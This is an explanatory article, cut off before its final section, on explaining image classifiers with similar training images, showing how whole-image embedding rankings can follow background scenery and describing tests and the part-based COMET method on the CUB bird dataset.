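# Ranking training images by part instead of whole image when explaining an image classifier

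## How similar training images are used to explain a classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list. Most are neural networks trained on many labelled photographs, and they output a label without a reason. One way to explain the label is to show similar training images. For example, if a bird classifier labels a photograph "Field Sparrow", the software can display the five training photographs closest to it by the network's own measure of similarity. The label looks sound if all five show Field Sparrows, and doubtful if they show a mixture of sparrow species.

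*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) gives the general form of such an explanation, in which the model labels an image "cat" because "similar images I saw in the past were also cat". *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (Yadav and Chaudhuri, 2021) traces the idea to the 1990s, before modern networks. These explanations are appealing because anyone can compare two pictures. However, people looking at the five photographs have their own sense of what makes two birds alike, and it differs from the measure the software uses to rank them.

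### Embeddings and distances

A neural network computes its answer in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. An *embedding* is the list of numbers that a chosen layer produces for an image. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) computes embeddings in a common way. Its 50-layer network, ResNet-50, represents a photograph near the final layer as a 7-by-7 grid of cells, with 2,048 numbers in each cell. Averaging over the 49 cells gives a single list of 2,048 numbers for the whole image. The average weights every cell equally, whether the cell covers a sparrow or the branch behind it.

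Two embeddings $a$ and $b$ can then be near or far apart. *Euclidean distance* is the straight-line distance between them:

$$\|a-b\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

*Cosine similarity* compares only their directions, and equals 1 when they point the same way:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can rank training images differently. For a query at (1, 1), a training image at (1, 0.5) is much closer than one at (3, 3) by Euclidean distance (0.5 against 2.83). But the image at (3, 3) has the higher cosine similarity (1 against 0.95) because it differs from the query only in length.

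Euclidean and cosine distance can rank neighbours differently, but they return the same neighbours in the same order once the software scales every embedding to length 1. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) gives the short proof: the squared Euclidean distance expands to $1 + 1 - 2\,a\cdot b$, which is exactly twice the cosine distance $1 - a\cdot b$. The shared order is not necessarily meaningful, however. Bouhsine concedes that if training left the relative scale of the coordinates arbitrary, rescaling the finished vectors cannot repair the angles between them.

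For ordinary classifiers, the choice between Euclidean distance and cosine similarity seems to matter little. Hanawa and colleagues checked how often the top-ranked training image belonged to the class that the network had predicted. With embeddings from the last hidden layer, the average was 0.880 for Euclidean distance and 0.888 for cosine similarity. With raw pixels, the averages were only 0.615 and 0.669. A measure that compares how each image would adjust the network's weights in training scored highest, at 0.996. That measure takes the class label as an input, which presumably helps on a test about classes.

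The same researchers also repeated each ranking on a network with random weights. A ranking that barely changes on an untrained network cannot explain the trained one. Rankings by last-layer distance passed this check, while rankings by pixel distance necessarily failed it, because they don't use the network.

### Prototypes and neighbours

Distances also make it possible to compare an image with a whole class. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, represent each class by a *prototype*, the mean of the embeddings of its example images:

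$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i)$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of example images of class $k$ and $f(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$. Their system assigns a new image to the class with the nearest prototype. The mean is a natural choice under squared Euclidean distance because it minimizes the total squared distance to the class's embedded examples. Cosine distance lacks this property, and it performed much worse in their experiments.

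A prototype is a point, and usually no training image lies exactly on it, so the software has to show people the closest training images instead. It can also sort a whole class by distance from the prototype, from most to least typical. A prototype that is an average can mislead when a class has distinct forms. For example, if the males and females of a species differ in plumage, the average may fall between them and resemble neither.

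A nearest-neighbour explanation uses individual images instead of an average. The version that Nguyen and colleagues tested finds the 20 training images nearest to the query by cosine distance and predicts their most common class. If 17 of the 20 are Field Sparrows, the prediction is "Field Sparrow" with a confidence of 85%. The user then sees up to five of the neighbours from that class. On bird photographs, this method identified the right species 85.46% of the time, compared with 85.83% for the network's own output layer. Its accuracy fell to 54.72% when the embeddings came from a network trained on general photographs instead of wildlife.

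People find such neighbours persuasive, perhaps too persuasive. In the bird part of the study, participants had to accept or reject the predicted species. Those who saw nearest neighbours rejected 33.22% of the wrong predictions, while those who saw no explanation rejected 41.22%. The comparison is imperfect because the groups judged different images and predictions, but the neighbours probably persuade people because they are chosen to resemble the query, whether or not the label is right.

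One remedy, used in *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), is to show one neighbour from each of the five most probable classes instead of five neighbours from the top class. In a study of 60 people, the accuracy of their accept-or-reject decisions rose from 54.55% to 64.58%. Users can compare several candidate species side by side this way, but they still have to find the differences themselves.

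### EBE-DNN, a whole-image explanation

Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) describe a very simple version of the technique, EBE-DNN, in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*. They train a ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and freeze its weights. They then choose one of its 20 convolutional layers and compute the embeddings of the test image and every training image at that layer. They use cosine similarity to find the *k* training images closest to the test image. With *k* = 10, their preferred value, the most common label among the ten images is the prediction, and the ten images, each with a weight of one tenth, are the explanation.

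The ten images fully explain the result of the neighbour vote, because no other images count in it. The label that the ResNet18 itself would output comes from its final layer, so the ten images do not fully explain that label. EBE-DNN can therefore substitute for the network only to the extent that the two give the same answers.

Dong and colleagues tested the method's accuracy on three standard collections of small images. For handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), the neighbours' vote was often more accurate than the network, with the best results from middle layers. For CIFAR-10, a collection of animals and vehicles, the vote matched the network's accuracy at layers 16 and 19 but dropped significantly at layer 15, where the neighbours included images from several other classes. The number of neighbours affected accuracy much less than the choice of layer.

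Two classifiers can be equally accurate but right on different images, so equal accuracy doesn't show that they agree. Yadav and Chaudhuri measured agreement directly, with 1,000 test images from each of two collections. On CIFAR-10, the label of the single nearest neighbour matched the network's label for 32.8% of images at the first layer, 75.6% after the main blocks and 88.1% at the last layer. Agreement rose with depth throughout, but they used a different network and sampled it at only four points, too few to detect a dip like the one at layer 15.

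The layer also changes how the neighbours resemble the query, so even for one network and one photograph there is no single set of most similar training images. For a blue car on a white background, the early layers in EBE-DNN return pictures with the same blue-and-white colouring and little else in common. Layers 7, 9 and 14 return cars with similar bonnets, headlights and visible tyres. The deepest layers return vehicles more generally, some of which look quite unlike the query.

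Dong and colleagues then infer from the neighbours which properties the network relies on. For a test image of a cat, they point to ear shape, facial structure and white fur around the mouth or chest. They make this inference by eye. Ten cats share many properties besides ears and fur, and the method outputs only one similarity value per image, which doesn't identify the shared property that produced it.

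A high rank also does not mean that a training image influenced the prediction. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) calls examples "influential" only if removing them from training would significantly change the model's behaviour, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explicitly does not claim this for examples retrieved by similarity. The difference can be large. In a *TRAK* (2023) experiment on CLIP, a network that embeds images and captions in one space, removing the 400 training examples with the highest estimated influence lowered the similarity of a target image to its caption by 0.36, while removing its 400 nearest neighbours lowered it by 0.11.

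### Birds, parts and concepts

Images of digits and clothing on plain backgrounds reveal little about whether a ranking follows the object or its surroundings. Most of the evidence comes from CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs that Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) gathered from Flickr and described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It has 11,788 images of 200 species, about 59 per species, and the usual split leaves roughly 30 of those for training. Some pairs of species are nearly indistinguishable even to expert birdwatchers, and many of the sparrows look alike. But photographs of the same species vary widely in lighting, background and pose, and branches hide parts of some perched birds.

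The annotations make the collection especially useful here. A *part* is a region of the bird's body, such as the beak, belly or tail. Five online workers marked the positions of 15 parts in each image, and the dataset records the median position of each part as a *keypoint*, along with whether the part is visible. Each image also has labels for 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups. Most attributes describe the colour, pattern or shape of a particular part; belly colour, for example, has 15 options. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that some of its images also appear in ImageNet, which is used for the initial training of many networks, so a network's initial training may have included some of the test images.

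A *concept* is a property or part that a person can name and look for in an image, such as "belly" or "red wing". Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a network that first scores a list of named concepts from the image, then predicts the class from those scores alone. A user of such a *concept bottleneck model* can correct a score, say by changing "black wing" from yes to no, and see whether the predicted species changes. On CUB, their best version misclassified 19.9% of the test images, against 17.5% for a standard network. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, note that CUB has since become the standard visual benchmark for such models.

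CUB has two kinds of concept labels. The original *per-image labels* record what one worker saw in one photograph, with a certainty score from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definite). Koh and colleagues found these noisy and replaced them with *class-level labels* decided by majority vote. If more than half of the crow images have the label "black wings", every crow image receives it. Koh and colleagues also cut the list from 312 attributes to 112. Class-level labels are more consistent, but a photograph can have a belly-colour label even when a branch covers the belly.

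A separate problem is the *background confound*, scenery that tends to appear with a class or object in the data, so that similar scenery is mistaken for similar objects. If most training photographs of a gull show water, a network can lower its training error by representing water, and a new picture of some other bird on a lake may be matched with the gulls. Whole-image neighbours have led to this kind of mistake. For example, Nguyen and colleagues found an ibex against a cloudy sky labelled "parachute".

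EBE-DNN produces a *whole-image ranking*, which orders the training images by the distance between embeddings of entire pictures. A *part ranking* instead orders them by the embedding of one named part, such as the beak. The photographer with the Field Sparrow has only a whole-image ranking. A single distance between whole images doesn't show whether the five neighbours share the sparrow's belly or beak, or only its pose and the sort of branch it sits on. The photographer needs to know this before treating the neighbours as evidence for or against the label.

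## Testing whether a whole-image ranking follows the background

A whole-image ranking can follow the branch even when the network tells sparrow species apart well, because a small bird fills few of the cells that go into the average.

### How averaging favours scenery

ResNet-50's last grid has 49 cells. Suppose the sparrow fills 10 of them. Let $f$ be the average of the features in those 10 cells, $b$ the average over the other 39, and $\alpha$ the share of cells that the bird fills, here about 0.2. The embedding of the whole image is then

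$$z = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)\,b$$

Now take a training image in which the bird fills the same share of the frame. If its object features differ from the query's by $\Delta f$ and its background features by $\Delta b$, the squared distance between the two embeddings is

$$\|\Delta z\|^2 = \alpha^2\|\Delta f\|^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\|\Delta b\|^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Delta f\cdot\Delta b$$

The last term is zero if the two differences are orthogonal, meaning that the network encodes a change of bird and a change of scenery along unrelated directions. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the remaining weights are 0.04 for the bird and 0.64 for the scenery, so a squared difference in scenery counts 16 times as much as an equal one in the bird.

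Two invented training images illustrate the effect. Image A shows another Field Sparrow in different scenery, and Image B shows a different species on a similar branch.

| Training image | Squared object difference | Squared background difference | Squared distance at α = 0.2 | Squared distance at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: same species, other scenery | 1 | 4 | 2.60 | 1.25 |
| B: other species, same scenery | 9 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 2.31 |

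With a small bird, B ranks first by a wide margin. With a bird that fills half the frame, A does. The order flips where the two distances are equal:

$$\alpha^2 + 4(1-\alpha)^2 = 9\alpha^2 + 0.25(1-\alpha)^2$$

This gives $(1-\alpha)/\alpha = \sqrt{8/3.75} \approx 1.46$, so $\alpha \approx 0.41$. The sparrow would have to fill at least 20 of the 49 cells for the right species to rank first. The object features distinguish the species correctly whatever the sparrow's size in the image, since they place the two Field Sparrows much closer together than two birds of different species.

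Retrieval experiments fit this pattern. *Patch-wise Retrieval* (2025) compared whole-image embeddings with embeddings of local patches in searches for a particular object. The whole-image embeddings did worse as the object took up less of the picture. *ILIAS* (2025), a large retrieval benchmark, found that general-purpose networks have the most room to improve on small objects and complex backgrounds. But small objects also lose detail, which would hurt retrieval even against a plain background. As *Beyond Resolution* (2026) points out, viewpoint, lighting, pose and background all vary at once between photographs, so an overall retrieval score cannot show which one caused a failure.

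### Where real networks depart from this model

The formula is exact for a plain average over cells that each contain only bird or only scenery. Few real cells do, because in a deep network a cell's *receptive field*, the area of the input image that can influence it, extends well beyond the cell's own patch. The cells covering the sparrow therefore carry some information about the branch.

Birds also appear at different sizes in different pictures. Two photographs of the same bird against the same background, taken at different zooms, differ by $(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)(f-b)$, so a ranking can rank them differently even though only the zoom has changed.

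Some networks replace the equal weights with *learned pooling*, in which training sets the weight of each cell. Then $\alpha$ is the total weight on the bird's cells, however many there are. For a small bird, it can be far above 0.2, but it can also be lower.

Transformers, the design behind many recent image networks, mix object and background information earlier. They cut the image into patches and, at each layer, update every patch with a weighted mix of information from the others, a step called *attention*. A patch showing a sparrow may therefore contain a lot of information about the branch even before pooling. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) measured this effect by comparing the features of an object's patches with the scene present and with it removed. The models tended to identify objects more accurately when those features changed less.

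The orthogonality assumption can also fail, most obviously under a background confound. If gulls nearly always appear over water, a network may encode "gull" and "water" along one direction. For a gull on grass and a sparrow on a lake, the bird difference and the background difference then point in opposite directions. This makes the last term in the distance negative, so the two images are closer than they would be if the differences were orthogonal.

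In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested how close an image's embedding is to the sum of the separate embeddings of its object and background. They used 300,000 composites, made by pasting random objects onto random scenes. The average cosine similarity between a composite's embedding and the sum was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer network that also learns from images and captions. It was 0.72 for a network trained on ImageNet labels and 0.66 for DINOv2, which learns from images alone.

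These scores probably overstate how well the sum matches the composite's embedding. Embeddings of natural images tend to point in similar directions, and if every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.6, a composite unrelated to its object and background would still score 0.67. This may also explain some of the gap between networks. The scores can't be used to estimate $\alpha$, because the sum gives object and background equal weight. Still, the additive model looks like a fair approximation for CLIP and SigLIP 2 and a rough one for DINOv2.

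### Swapping the background

The most direct test is to keep the bird, change the background and rank the training images again. CUB supplies an outline of each bird, so software can cut out the Field Sparrow, paste it onto a lake, a lawn and a dozen other scenes, and retrieve the nearest training images for each composite. The ranking follows the bird if most of the original neighbours appear for every composite, and the background if the lake composite retrieves birds on lakes.

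A loose outline spoils the test because it includes a rim of the old branch with the bird. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) addresses this with two outlines per image, one for cutting out the object without any background and another for removing the object from the scene without leaving traces of it. A generative model then fills the hole.

Pasting also causes changes unrelated to the new background, such as hard edges and mismatched light, so the test needs a control that pastes the sparrow onto other branches like its own. Only neighbours lost beyond the number lost in the control count against the ranking. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) found that object recognition declines steadily as the background becomes less related to the object. A sparrow in a swimming pool is therefore a harsher test than a sparrow on a lawn, and it makes sense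 to report results for both.

Earlier work used such swaps to test classifiers' labels instead of rankings. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues separated the objects and backgrounds of ImageNet photographs and recombined them. They found that classifiers could score well above chance from the background alone.

*NearID* (Cvejic, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test of the comparison between images A and B. Each trial compares a picture of an object with two other images. One shows the same object against a different background. The other shows a similar-looking but different object, which an image generator has painted into the original background. The network passes if it gives the image of the same object the higher similarity to the starting picture, which random guessing would do half the time.

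| Network | Trials won | Objects with every trial won |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 20.9% | 10.3% |
| DINOv2 | 34.6% | 20.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 48.8% | 30.7% |
| SigLIP 2 with retrained pooling | 99.7% | 99.2% |

CLIP preferred the lookalike in the familiar scene almost four times out of five. These rates don't carry over directly to bird photographs, because the objects were rigid, the scenes were synthetic, and the lookalike had exactly the same background as the original, which almost never happens with two real photographs. In the model's terms, B's background difference is close to zero in this test.

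Learned pooling reduces the background's influence only if its training rewards that. For the last row, Cvejic and colleagues froze the rest of SigLIP 2 and retrained only the pooling step, about 3.6% of the network's weights, to rank the same object above a lookalike and a lookalike above an unrelated object. The retrained model won nearly every trial, so the patches must already have contained the features that distinguish the objects. SigLIP 2's standard pooling is also learned, but it was trained to match images with captions, which presumably describe scenes as well as objects.

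When the rival differed from the original in one altered part, CLIP, DINOv2 and the standard SigLIP 2 won no trials, and SigLIP 2 with retrained pooling won only 46.5%.

### Removing the object

The reverse test is to remove the bird, fill the gap with plausible background and rank the training images again. If a neighbour keeps its rank, the bird cannot be the reason. This test shows whether the background alone is enough to produce the ranking, whereas swapping the background shows whether that change is enough to alter it.

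In *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran a removal test on a harder task than naming species. The software had to find other photographs of the same individual jaguar, which experts recognize by its spots. The test used each of 371 photographs from the Brazilian Pantanal as a query against the other 370. The score was *mean average precision*, which reaches 1 when, for every query, all other photographs of the same jaguar rank ahead of the rest.

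Sixteen existing models were each scored twice, once on jaguars cut out of their backgrounds and once on backgrounds with the jaguar painted out. The ratio of the background score to the jaguar score should be low if a model relies on the animal.

| Model | Background score ÷ jaguar score |
|---|---|
| MiewID-MSv2 (trained on wildlife) | 0.52 |
| DINOv3, summary token | 0.77 |
| DINOv3, average over patches | 0.82 |
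| ResNet-50 | 0.90 |
| EfficientNetV2-M (same design as MiewID-MSv2, general training) | 1.03 |
| I-JEPA | 1.17 |

Three of the 16 models had ratios above 1, and a fourth was at 1.00. Those three were better at finding the right jaguar from an empty riverbank than from the jaguar itself. Good retrieval on the full photographs did not guarantee a low ratio, since the DINOv3 version with a ratio of 0.77 had the second-best score. Judging by the two models with the same architecture, training mattered more than network design. DINOv3's ratio was slightly higher with a plain average over patches than with its learned summary, as the averaging model would predict, but a gap of 0.05 on one species is weak evidence.

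To remove the jaguar from each image, Rueda-Toicen and colleagues filled the hole with generated vegetation and water, because simply blacking it out leaves a jaguar-shaped hole that reveals pose and framing.

The ratio has two weaknesses as a measure of how much a model relies on the background in intact photographs. A model that performs poorly on cut-outs gets a high ratio even if it relies little on the background when the jaguar is present. Also, several photographs of one jaguar may come from a single encounter, in which case the riverbank does identify the animal. The near-duplicate filter compared only the cut-out jaguars, so it would have missed two pictures of one riverbank with the animal in different poses. However, *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification* (2026) supports the general finding, as it also reports retrieving the right animals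 more often than chance from images that contained only such incidental cues.

### Scoring neighbours for scenery and object

A third check needs no edited images. For each neighbour, someone records separately whether it shares the query's species and whether it shares the query's scenery. In *Concept Retrieval*, Nizan, Shrout and Tal (2025) observe that each neighbour of an image typically shares at least one concept with it, but different neighbours may share different concepts. For example, one neighbour may be retrieved because of the sparrow and another because of the branch.

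The counts mean little without base rates, because a common background can outnumber the species even in a ranking that favours the species more strongly. Suppose that 16 of the sparrow's 20 nearest neighbours sit on bare branches and only 6 are Field Sparrows. If 30% of all training images show bare branches, a random list of 20 would contain 6 of them on average, so the ranking has raised that number less than threefold. Field Sparrows make up about 30 of CUB's 6,000 or so training images, so a random list would contain 0.1 of them on average, and the ranking has raised that number sixtyfold.

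This doesn't rule out that the ranking follows the background. Field Sparrows may favour bare branches, so the neighbours from other species are better evidence. If all six Field Sparrows are on branches, then so are 10 of the other 14 birds, when chance would put about four there. The ranking in this example follows both the species and the branch.

Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, split a similarity score into concepts without hand labels. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild embeddings from a few ingredients at a time, gives them a dictionary of concept directions $v_k$. Each embedding $a$ is then roughly a sum of these directions, with amounts $u_k$. To find how much concept $k$ contributes to the similarity $s$ of two images, they subtract it from one embedding,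 then from the other, and add up the two drops:

$$e_k = \big[s(a_1,a_2)-s(a_1-u_{1k}v_k,\,a_2)\big]+\big[s(a_1,a_2)-s(a_1,\,a_2-u_{2k}v_k)\big]$$

Roberts and colleagues applied this to photographs of clothing, using DINOv3 and a dictionary of 1,500 concepts. For a striped shirt and a striped blouse, the top concept was stripes, and the rest of the top five included the neckline and a concept that seemed to represent the contrast between the garment and the background. The contrast concept also helped explain why a cluster of striped tops resembled the shirt. They expect such background concepts in any network that hasn't been specially trained for the subject.

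This evidence consists of examples and doesn't show how much of the similarity came from the background. The method could measure this. If similarity is a dot product and the dictionary rebuilds the embeddings perfectly, the contributions add up to exactly $2s$, so the share of concept $k$ is $e_k/(2s)$. The concept names are less certain, because people assign them by looking at the patches that activate each concept most. A concept vector can also include background, as *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) documents.

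### What would clear a ranking

A ranking passes if it keeps about as many of its neighbours when the bird is moved to new scenery as when the bird is moved to similar scenery (the control). When the bird is removed, few of the original neighbours should remain. Neighbours of other species should share the query's scenery about as often as random training images do.

Getting the same neighbours after removing the bird suggests that the original ranking followed the background. Merely getting many gulls doesn't. Without the bird, the network can only rank by scenery, so if gulls live near water, the list will contain more gulls than chance would give, even if the original ranking followed the bird.

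None of these measures has an agreed cut-off, so a tester should set one before looking at the results. The test also needs more than one photograph, since $\alpha$ changes with the size of the bird. A ranking that passes may still follow the bird's pose or the lighting.

### Which pairs CLIP and DINO treat as similar

A network that learns from captions might be less prone to match scenery, because captions name objects. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Data or Language Supervision*. They trained a CLIP and a DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, with the same design on the same 10 million images, so the captions were the main difference. The two were about equally accurate on ImageNet, at 65.8% and 66.4%. Liu and colleagues then searched for pairs of images whose cosine similarity was above 0.8 in one network and below 0.5 in the other.

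The pairs that only CLIP rated as similar shared a type of object or a piece of text, even when their style or context differed, while those that only DINO rated as similar shared colours and visual style. CLIP also separated the bird species in CUB more accurately, at 52.3% against 43.0% for DINO. Because backgrounds often fill most of a photograph and set its colours, DINO's rankings might follow the background more than CLIP's. Liu and colleagues did not measure this, as their numerical checks used images of letters and of simple patterns such as grids and dots.

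The trials by Cvejic and colleagues gave the opposite result, with CLIP preferring the lookalike in the familiar scene more often than DINOv2 did. The two studies used different networks, and the publicly released CLIP and DINOv2 differ in much more than the use of captions. But the results are also compatible. Liu and colleagues' examples involve clearly different types of object, so $\|\Delta f\|$ is large and can outweigh a change of scenery. For a lookalike, $\|\Delta f\|$ is small, so the scenery determines the ranking. Two species of sparrow are closer to lookalikes than to different types of object, so a network's ability to group dogs with dogs is weak evidence that it ranks sparrow images by the bird rather than the background.

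### Removing scenery from the embedding

Most attempts to remove scenery use *Waterbirds*, a dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020 by pasting birds from CUB onto photographs of land and water. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the standard training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, while the test set includes all four combinations of bird and background in meaningful numbers. The usual measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination the classifier handles worst. A classifier that relies on the background can have high average accuracy but very low worst-group accuracy.

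Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, decomposed CLIP's embeddings into 50 concepts and deleted those that matched descriptions of backgrounds. Without retraining, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.1% to 60.7%, and average accuracy from 84.8% to 89.6%. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 concepts raised worst-group accuracy to only 39.0%, so the gain came from deleting the background concepts and not from compressing the embeddings. The background information in CLIP's embeddings was therefore causing labeling errors, and much of it could be separated from information about the bird. About four in ten images in the worst group were still misclassified.

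Zaazou and Thomas go further and retrain the network. They paste one cut-out bird onto 10 random backgrounds and average the embeddings. In the additive model, the average over $K$ backgrounds is

$$\alpha f + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k$$

As $K$ grows, the second term approaches the same constant for every bird, so it has less and less effect on the distance between two birds. The retraining then moves each composite's embedding towards the average for its bird. The paper's hardest version of Waterbirds has no mismatched birds in training. There, a simple classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 24.5% on CLIP's original embeddings, and the same kind of classifier reached 91.8% on the retrained ones. Ordinary training on the same composites, with the correct labels, reached 71.4%.

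The averaging step alone could test whether a ranking follows the background, but only if it covers both the query and the training images. Averaging only the query leaves each training image with its own background, so the ranking would favour training images with typical backgrounds.

The method doesn't need perfect outlines. Worst-group accuracy was 91.6% with accurate outlines, 89.9% when they were too wide and 90.5% when they were too tight. It fell to 82.5% with rectangles, which include much of the original background. A background-swap test can probably also tolerate outlines that are somewhat too wide or too tight.

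The remedy greatly reduced CLIP's accuracy on other tasks. The original CLIP recognized 81% of ocean scenes and 93% of classrooms, and the retrained version recognized 1% and 0%. Further training of the whole network on ordinary confounded data also undid much of the benefit. A model can also do well on Waterbirds but poorly on natural photographs. In one variant, Zaazou and Thomas replaced the averaged embeddings with two arbitrary targets, one for waterbirds and one for landbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on Waterbirds, but it was 11.7% and 7.1% on natural photographs of two other pairs of birds.

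Retraining also poses a problem for explanation because it produces a different network, and a clean ranking from the new network doesn't explain the old network's labels.

### When the classifier itself relies on scenery

A whole-image ranking that follows the background may still explain the classifier faithfully. If a classifier labels a bird "gull" because of the water, a list of training images full of lakes reflects that, though a reader would be wrong to conclude that the *birds* look alike. A ranking that showed only gull-like beaks would hide the real reason for the label, so it would be a worse explanation for anyone auditing the classifier.

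The objection is right whenever the label depends on the scenery, but a ranking full of lakes doesn't establish that it does. The label and the ranking use the same embedding in different ways. The network's final layer gives each class $c$ a weight vector $w_c$ and, apart from a constant, scores the class by $w_c\cdot z$. Changing the background by $\Delta b$ shifts the lead of class $c$ over class $d$ by

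$$(1-\alpha)\,(w_c-w_d)\cdot\Delta b$$

If $\Delta b$ is orthogonal to $w_c-w_d$, this shift is zero, however much the background changes. But the distance between embeddings weights every direction equally. A network can therefore represent water in detail without using it to distinguish gulls from terns, and still produce a whole-image ranking sorted by water.

Swapping the background and recording the classifier's own prediction along with the neighbours separates the cases.

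| After the swap | Neighbours change | Neighbours stay |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted class changes** | The label depends on scenery, and the ranking reflects it | The label depends on scenery, and the ranking hides it |
| **Predicted class stays** | The ranking follows scenery that the label does not need | No sign of reliance on scenery in either |

The tester should record the class scores as well as the label, because a swap can reduce the top class's lead without changing the label. The earlier control is needed here too, since clumsy pasting can also change a prediction. The objection always holds for EBE-DNN's own prediction, because that prediction is a vote among the neighbours.

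A classifier can depend on the background much more for some classes than for others. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) used an image generator to place objects from 33 classes in 20 kinds of scene, and CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 percentage points on average. It hardly fell at all for three of the classes and fell by more than 50 points for three others. Neighbours with matching scenery could be a useful warning for the classes that are sensitive to background, but they would do little to explain the label for the stable ones. Because classes differ this much, a single verdict on the whole classifier would be wrong for many of them.

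One of the methods Zaazou and Thomas compared keeps the features of a conventionally trained network and refits only the final layer, on data with equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background. On the standard version of Waterbirds with CLIP, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 72.6% for conventional fine-tuning. The labels had come to depend much less on the background, but the whole-image ranking would be identical before and after, because refitting the final layer doesn't change the embeddings.

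## Ranking by one part: the COMET method and what it showed

Scenery can dominate a whole-image ranking because it fills most of the cells that go into the embedding. A direct remedy is to compute the distance on one part of the bird, such as the beak or belly. *Concept Learners for Few-Shot Learning* (Cao, Brbić and Leskovec, 2020), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021, describes an early version of this idea called COMET.

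COMET is mainly a classifier for *few-shot learning*, which means recognizing new classes from a handful of labelled examples. Cao and colleagues trained it on 100 of CUB's species, tuned it on another 50 and tested it on the remaining 50. In each test, COMET received either one labelled photograph (*1-shot*) or five (*5-shot*) of each of five unseen species, and had to assign further photographs to those species. It classifies a bird by measuring how far each of its parts is from the typical version of that part in each species. The part rankings are a by-product, made by sorting photographs by these distances.

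### How COMET turns a part into a ranking

An image $x$ is stored as a list of $D$ numbers. For each part $j$, COMET uses a *mask* $c^{(j)}$, a list of $D$ zeros and ones that marks which numbers belong to the part. On CUB, the ones form a box of fixed size around the part's keypoint, so the beak mask moves with the beak from one photograph to the next. Multiplying the image by the mask entry by entry, written $x \circ c^{(j)}$, sets every number outside the box to zero.

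An embedding function $f^{(j)}$, which is a neural network, turns the masked image into an embedding of the part. COMET then averages these embeddings over the labelled photographs of a species:

$$p_k^{(j)} = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f^{(j)}\big(x_i \circ c^{(j)}\big)$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of labelled photographs of species $k$, and $p_k^{(j)}$ is the *concept prototype* of part $j$ for that species, such as the average Field Sparrow belly. This is the prototype of Snell and colleagues, computed for each part instead of for the whole image. In the 1-shot setting, the average is over a single photograph.

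For a new photograph $x$, let $d_k^{(j)}(x)$ be the Euclidean distance between its embedding of part $j$ and the prototype $p_k^{(j)}$. COMET adds up these distances over all parts and converts the totals into probabilities:

$$P(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(-\sum_j d_k^{(j)}(x)\big)}{\sum_{k'}\exp\big(-\sum_j d_{k'}^{(j)}(x)\big)}$$

The species $k$ with the smallest total distance gets the highest probability. The denominator makes the probabilities of the candidate species $k'$ add up to 1. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct species. Because the sum weights all parts equally, a part with distances on a larger scale would outweigh the others, so Cao and colleagues normalize the network's layers to keep the distances comparable.

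Sorting photographs by $d_k^{(j)}$, for a fixed part $j$ and species $k$, ranks them by that part. The photographs may all come from species $k$ or from several species. If the part is the belly, this ranks them by resemblance to a typical belly of species $k$. The photographer with the Field Sparrow needs a slightly different ranking, by resemblance to the belly in a particular picture. To produce it, the software would have to replace the prototype with that picture's own belly embedding. The formulas allow this, but the published examples all use prototypes.

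COMET also treats the whole image as a "concept", with a mask of all ones. On CUB the sum therefore has 16 terms, 15 for the annotated parts and one for the whole image. Sorting training images by the whole-image distance gives a whole-image ranking, so a single trained system can rank by part or by whole image.

The CUB version also departs from the formulas to save time. It passes the whole photograph through one shared network and applies each mask to the resulting grid of features, rather than masking the photograph 16 times. The two rankings then use the same features and differ only in which cells count, so the comparison is well controlled. However, features inside the beak box can carry information from pixels just outside it. Cao and colleagues report similar performance whether the mask is applied to the photograph or to the features, but similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that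 the part embeddings contain equally little background.

Background enters the classification in two other ways. The sum always includes the whole-image term, and COMET substitutes the whole-image prototype for any part the annotators marked as not visible. A bird photographed from the side hides one eye, one leg and one wing, so the whole image may stand in for several parts.

### Which part mattered

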